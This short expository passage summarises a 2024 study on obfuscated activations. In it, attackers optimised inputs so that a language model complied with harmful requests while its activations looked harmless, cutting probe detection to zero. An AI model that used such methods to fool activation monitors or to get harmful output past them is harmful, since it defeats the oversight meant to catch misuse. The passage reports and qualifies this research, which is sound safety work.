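Activations can also mislead an observer when someone tries to disguise them. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey, Serrano and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model comply with harmful requests while its activations looked harmless. Their attacks often cut a probe's detection rate from 100% to zero and still got the harmful response 90% of the time. On a harder task, writing database queries, the disguise made the model's work worse. An outside attacker who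 could optimise against the probe chose the inputs, so this doesn't show that a model could disguise its own activations unaided.
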